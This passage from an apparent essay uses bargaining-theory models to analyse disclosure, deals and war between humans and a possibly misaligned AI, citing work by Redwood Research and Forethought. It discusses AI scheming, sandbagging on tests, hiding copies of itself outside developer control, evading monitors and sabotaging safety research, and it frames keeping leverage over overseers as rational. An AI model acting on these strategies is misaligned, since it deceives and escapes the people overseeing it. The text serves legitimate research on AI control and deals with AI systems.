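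A deal is still possible if the two sides disagree somewhat about who would win. With costs of 0.2 for humans and 0.1 for the AI, their estimates of their own chances of winning only have to add up to less than 1.3. If the AI puts its chance at 0.4, for example, humans can put theirs at anything below 0.9. A more destructive war would raise these costs and so leave room for larger disagreements.

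Overconfidence could still leave no room for a deal. Goldstein fears that many humans will see AI systems as obedient tools that could never be real opponents, and so in effect put their own chance of winning at 1. In this example, they would then insist on at least 0.8 of the resources, while the AI would leave them no more than 0.7. Disclosure would have to lower their estimate by more than 0.1 before any deal became possible. A dramatic demonstration might lower it more effectively than a table of test scores, but humans who were sure of winning might see no reason to ask for one.

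Goldstein recommends better tests of military capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games involving AI. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyze data similarly to humans. This would address the disagreement that remains after full disclosure, but humans would have to do it before the crisis, while they still control the design.

### What the proof would expose, and what humans would have to reveal

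Proving its capabilities could also weaken an AI, as it can weaken a state. If an AI showed that it could break into a computer network, the owners could fix the flaw it had used. If it gave humans a copy of itself to test, they could keep attacking the copy until they found a method that worked, and that method might work against every identical system. Conditional disclosure would avoid this only if humans could bind themselves not to use what they had learned.

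The AI would need information from humans too. Suppose it has disclosed everything about itself but does not know how strong human defenses are. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning if their defenses are strong and 0.4 if they are weak, and war again reduces the payoff to humans by 0.2 and to the AI by 0.1. Humans with strong defenses would accept no less than 0.5 of the resources, while humans with weak defenses would accept as little as 0.2.

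If the AI makes the offer, it can avoid war by leaving humans 0.5 and keeping 0.5 for itself. If it leaves them only 0.2, weak humans accept and it gets 0.8, but strong humans fight, and war is worth 0.2 to it. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that humans are strong, the smaller offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 to it, which is more than 0.5, so it makes that offer. The risk of war is then 40 percent, even though the AI has no private information.

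To remove this risk, humans would have to show how well they could detect an attack, shut down data centers or use other AI systems to defend themselves. Each of these defenses could become less effective once the AI knew about it. METR worries that models may learn to evade the systems that monitor them, and a description of those systems would make evasion easier. Humans might therefore refuse to disclose their capabilities for the same reason the AI might.

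Humans would also have to reveal their resolve. Goldstein notes that data centers may be in cities, so an attack on an AI could kill many civilians. An AI would want to know whether a government would order such an attack, but the government may not know until it has to decide, and it can't provide copies of its leaders for testing. The government might also be unable to disclose everything on the human side, because private companies keep some of their strongest models secret from it.

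### How disclosure could increase the risk

Disclosure might alert humans to a dispute they did not know existed. An AI that revealed goals in conflict with human ones would give humans a reason to turn it off, even if it had no plans to fight. Proof that it was still growing more powerful could have the same effect. Humans would want this information, so these dangers are a poor argument for withholding it. But disclosure could still lead to a war that secrecy would have postponed.

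Clifton warns that a modest improvement in disclosure or commitment could make war more likely, even though perfect disclosure and commitment might remove some of its causes. For example, if AI systems became somewhat better at making believable commitments, they might make more threats and end up carrying out more of them.

An imperfect test of strength can do similar damage. Suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of being strong. Humans would have a 40 percent chance of beating a strong AI and a 70 percent chance of beating a weak one, and war would cause each side the same losses as before. A strong AI would accept no less than 0.5 of the resources, and a weak one would accept 0.2. Humans can safely demand 0.5, or they can demand 0.8 and risk war with a strong AI. The risk is worth taking only if they think the AI is less than 50 percent likely to be strong, so without a test they demand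 0.5 and there is no war.

Now suppose humans use a test that a weak AI always fails and a strong AI sometimes fails. A pass proves that the AI is strong, and humans demand 0.5. After a failure, they are less inclined to believe that it is strong:

| Chance that a strong AI passes | Humans' estimate, after a failure, that the AI is strong | Overall risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 0 |
| 50% | 43% | 30% |
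| 80% | 23% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

A test can lead to war if it is accurate enough to change what humans demand but is not perfect, because a strong AI that fails it will face a demand it will not accept. The AI might fail because the test was badly designed, or because it had hidden its strength in earlier tests and could not convince humans in time. Humans would still have reason to use the test that a strong AI passes half the time, because it raises their expected share from 0.50 to 0.53 despite the 30 percent risk of war.

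## What bargaining leverage an AI would give up, and what it could get in return

Better information can help humans and leave the AI worse off. The imperfect test that a strong AI passes half the time raises humans' expected share slightly but lowers the AI's from 0.50 to 0.38. A perfect test would raise humans' expected share to 0.62 and also leave the AI with 0.38. An AI that didn't yet know how strong it was would refuse both tests unless humans offered it something in return.

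### What secrecy is worth

The AI loses its informational rent, which averages 0.078 of the prize in the example with hidden resolve. It also loses the option to bluff, because humans who could check its resolve would ignore any bluff.

An AI can put off disclosing information, but it can't take the information back afterwards. What humans learn in one dispute may also weaken the AI in later disputes, including ones neither side has foreseen.

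If war comes anyway, the AI has lost the advantage of surprise. In the earlier example based on Slantchev's model, a strong side that loses this advantage can expect 0.4 from war instead of 0.6.

Some methods, such as exploiting a software flaw that humans can repair, stop working altogether once humans know about them. The AI might reveal one flaw and keep others secret, but humans would then look for more of the same kind. Repairing the flaw would benefit humans even if they never fought the AI, because other attackers could have found it too, so they have a reason to offer something in return for the information.

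### Deterrence by doubt

An AI may also be safer while humans are unsure what it could do to them. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modeled this for states, with a small power that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. Their examples include Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about Iraq's weapons.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A has a 40 percent chance of being a dove, which never attacks, and a 20 percent chance of being a hawk, which always does. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which wants to attack only if B is unarmed. B loses 1 from an attack if it is unarmed and 0.5 if it is armed. B can give up 0.1 to run a weapons program that succeeds half the time. An opportunist's payoff from attacking is 0.2, minus 2 if B turns out to be armed. A loses 1 if it leaves an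 armed B alone.

| | Inspectors reveal whether B is armed | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B tries to arm | 100% | 40% |
| Chance that B ends up armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that A attacks | 40% | 40% |
| B's expected loss | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| An opportunist's expected loss | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With inspections, B always tries to arm because opportunists will attack if they learn that it is unarmed. B needs weapons less without inspections, because it can rely partly on opportunists' doubt about whether it is armed. Both sides are better off without inspections in this example, though the risk of attack is the same.

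The result depends on the numbers. If weapons were expensive enough, B would not arm even with inspections, and A would gain nothing from leaving B's strength in doubt. Doubt can also hurt B, because some opportunists will mistakenly attack B when it is armed.

In the full model, an armed B may hide its weapons even though showing them would deter an opportunist. There is a small chance that B is reckless enough to share them with terrorists, and A might take an open display as a sign of that recklessness. An AI that revealed a dangerous ability could face the same suspicion.

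An AI's equivalent of a weapons program might be hiding copies of itself outside its developer's control. If disclosure would show humans that they could safely delete the AI, it would have a reason to hide copies first. But humans may be able to watch an AI more closely than one state can watch another. If they could detect an attempt to hide copies, the threat of being shut down might deter the AI from trying.

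### A weak AI, a strong AI and a growing one

An AI that humans overestimate has the most to lose from disclosure. In the example with hidden resolve, the AI with a cost of war of 0.4 gets 0.35 of the prize while humans are unsure of that cost, but 0.10 once they know it. In the example with hidden strength, the weakest AI would win a war 20 percent of the time, and its share falls from 0.30 to 0.10 once humans know this.

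An AI that humans underestimate can gain by proving its strength, but only if they leave it part of what both sides save by avoiding war. The strongest AI in the example with hidden strength expects 0.6 from war. If it proves its strength, it still gets only 0.6 when humans make the demand, but it gets 0.7 when the two sides share the savings equally. The proof might also expose a weakness. With an equal split, the AI gains only if the proof lowers its chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points.

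An AI that is still growing stronger may lose the time it needs if humans discover its growth. In the earlier example of preventive war, all the prizes together are worth 10. The AI could get 8.5 if it hid its growth until the second round, leaving humans 1.5. If humans discovered the growth and attacked, the AI could expect 1 and humans 6.

If there is a 50 percent chance that humans discover the growth in time, secrecy is worth 4.75 to the AI and 3.75 to humans. The remaining 1.5 of the total is the expected loss from war. If the AI disclosed its plans and stopped growing, both sides would be better off with any division that gave the AI between 4.75 and 6.25.

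But such a division would leave humans at most 5.25, and they could expect 6 by attacking the AI once it had stopped growing. The AI would therefore disclose only if humans could commit to not attacking it. If the chance of discovery were above 60 percent, the AI would accept less than 4, so humans would have no reason to break the agreement.

### What could pay for disclosure

In the example with hidden resolve, full disclosure raises humans' average share by 0.144, from 0.556 to 0.700, and lowers the AI's by 0.078, from 0.378 to 0.300. If humans gave the AI more than 0.078 but less than 0.144 in return, both would be better off on average.

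An AI that already knows its own resolve won't care about the average. The table shows how a payment of 0.1 would affect different AIs.

| AI's cost of war | Share without disclosure | Share with full disclosure | Share with disclosure and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The 37.5 percent of possible AIs with a cost above 0.25 do worse than they would if nobody could prove anything. Refusing the payment wouldn't protect them, because humans would take a refusal as a sign of low resolve.

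One solution is to agree before the AI knows how resolved or strong it will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some agreements about the long-term future benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so waiting for better information can rule them out. But an early agreement has to hold even after one side learns that it would have done better without it.

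Humans could also reward an AI for disclosing its resolve by limiting how they use that information. Suppose they promised never to demand more than 0.65 from an AI that disclosed. No AI would then lose by disclosing, there would be no war, and humans would get 0.622 on average instead of 0.556. The promise would be hardest to keep with the least resolved AI, because humans would have promised to leave it at least 0.35 while knowing that it would accept 0.10.

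### Rights that make peace worth more

Humans could also reduce the risk of war by giving the AI more to lose. Goldstein suggests granting AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans, an idea he developed with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Both sides would then lose that trade if they fought. As Salib puts it in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." He doesn't think AI systems would need to be conscious to have these rights, since corporations already have them and aren't conscious.

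Fearon's model can illustrate how much trade could help. In the example with hidden resolve, suppose war would end trade worth 0.1 of the disputed prize to each side, adding 0.1 to each side's cost of war. Humans still demand 0.65, but fewer AIs are resolved enough to refuse, so the risk of war falls from 37.5 to 12.5 percent. If the trade were worth 0.15 to each side, there would be no war. The AI would not have to disclose anything or give up its informational rent.

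The calculation assumes that trade doesn't change who would win. An AI that could own property might spend its income on computing power, which would make it stronger and could give humans a reason to attack early. Goldstein's other proposals, such as giving AI systems a territory of their own or a part in democratic government, could shift power too.

The rights would also have to last. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an AI might fear that humans would seize its property because few people would object. People often object when a government takes someone else's property because theirs could be next, but they may not see the seizure of an AI's property as a threat to their own.

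### Paying an AI to reveal that it is misaligned

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research proposal by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, concerns deals with a schemer, an AI that hides goals its developers would not want and works against its developers when it can. The proposal is aimed at schemers that would have little chance in a war, with at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, because a stronger one could demand far more.

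The AI would give up most of its leverage in return for payment. It would demonstrate that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal the security flaws it knew about and the signals its copies could use to collude. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, since an AI can't enforce a contract in court. Most of the money would stay in escrow until there were better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

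The AI might accept a deal with humans because its alternatives are poor. It can expect a more capable successor to replace it, and the successor may not share its goals. It could secretly help the successor take power and hope for a reward, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists, whereas humans can negotiate with the AI now.

The same weakness limits what the AI can demand. Humans may also find a deal worthwhile for only a short time. *A taxonomy of barriers* points out that while a developer's controls work almost perfectly, it gets what it wants from the AI without giving anything in return. If capabilities then jump, the AI may want more than the developer can offer.

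Training an AI to avoid risk could reduce what it would demand in a deal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose an AI valued resources at their square root. It would then accept a quarter of the prize instead of an even chance of winning all of it, even if fighting used up no resources. With only a 10 percent chance of winning, it would accept 1 percent of the prize. Humans could therefore offer much less, provided that the training still worked on an AI whose other goals had gone wrong.

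At least one small test has used real money. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

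The test suggests that a model may reveal an objection if it has a way to do so, but it doesn't show that a model would reveal one in exchange for payment. Claude 3 Opus also had little leverage to lose. A more capable model might suspect that the offer was a test and hide its objections.

### Whether an AI would believe the offer

In all these deals, humans may have a reason to break their promise once they have the information. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle. An AI may refuse to start negotiating, because humans could remember what they learned from it, while the AI would by default forget the conversation. Developers might therefore have to promise to compensate the AI for the negotiation itself.

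The less the AI trusts humans to keep a promise of compensation, the more they must promise. In the example with hidden resolve, the AI loses 0.078 on average from disclosure, so if it thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that humans will keep their promise, they must promise it about 0.098. Humans gain only 0.144 from disclosure, so if the AI puts that chance below about 54 percent, any promise large enough to make up for its loss would exceed their gain.

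AI systems have good reason to doubt what humans tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that humans routinely lie to them in tests and that developers largely control what they see and believe. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies choose a string of text and promise never to lie to an AI when that string is present. The companies would filter the string out of messages from outside users, so that nobody else could use it to make a lie believable.

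The better humans become at convincing an AI of something false, the less reason it has to believe a genuine offer. But a promise never to lie would rule out many tests that put a model in a fictional crisis. An honesty string, which the company would include only in truthful messages, would allow some deception to continue elsewhere. The AI could rely on the string only if the company never used it with a lie, even when lying to a dangerous AI would be very useful.

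Immediate payment avoids much of the problem. *A taxonomy of barriers* recommends deals in which the AI reveals something that humans can check at once and receives a payment that they can't easily take back. Such deals work better for evidence of past sabotage than for a promise not to seize power, which humans could verify only much later.

Small payments would not settle a dispute with very high stakes. One response to *Being honest with AIs* argues that a company could not fairly compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world, because the company doesn't have that much to give. Another argues that when the stakes are high, a promise made in good faith also needs an enforceable contract. A company also can't make commitments on behalf of a government or the rest of humanity, and a government might object to a private firm negotiating with an AI known to be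 dangerous.

### Whether an AI should keep any leverage

The usual response to a misaligned AI is to detect it, contain it and shut it down. *Agenda*, a proposal for institutions that would let humans trade with partly misaligned AI systems, accepts that this makes sense up to a point but argues that many such systems would have room to negotiate.

Humans have good reasons to insist that an AI disclose what it is hiding without being paid. Its hidden flaws and copies give it leverage only because it could use them to do harm. Payment might also encourage the behavior it is meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of offering an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed. The AI might then scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

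An AI that shared human goals would have little reason to demand something in return for disclosing private information. In the earlier example about spite, an AI that cares only about its own share will fight rather than leave humans more than 0.7. If it valued each unit that humans received half as much as one of its own, it would let them keep almost everything rather than fight. But humans would still have to find out whether the AI cared about them. Even an AI that shared human goals might refuse to tell one company about a method it thought too dangerous to reveal.

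The argument for leaving an AI some leverage is strongest when humans can't force it to reveal everything. A misaligned AI that expects humans to retrain or delete it once it tells the truth has little reason to be honest. Salib points out that a deal could still be bad for such an AI if telling the truth meant losing the chance to do work it cared about.

Pushing an AI down to its reservation value is also risky. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning and a cost of war of 0.05, so it expects 0.05 from fighting. If humans offer it exactly 0.05, a small error in their estimate of its strength or resolve could start a war. If they offer 0.10, they give up another 0.05 of the prize but leave room for error.

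An AI can have leverage without being able to win a war. If humans benefit from its work, they lose more by going to war with it, even though the AI is no more likely to win. It could therefore reveal its hidden flaws and any hidden copies of itself and still have something to trade. But this leverage lasts only while humans need its work, and an early AI can expect a better system to replace it. It would want to receive what it was promised before then, or have it held by someone who would still honor the deal once the AI was no longer useful.
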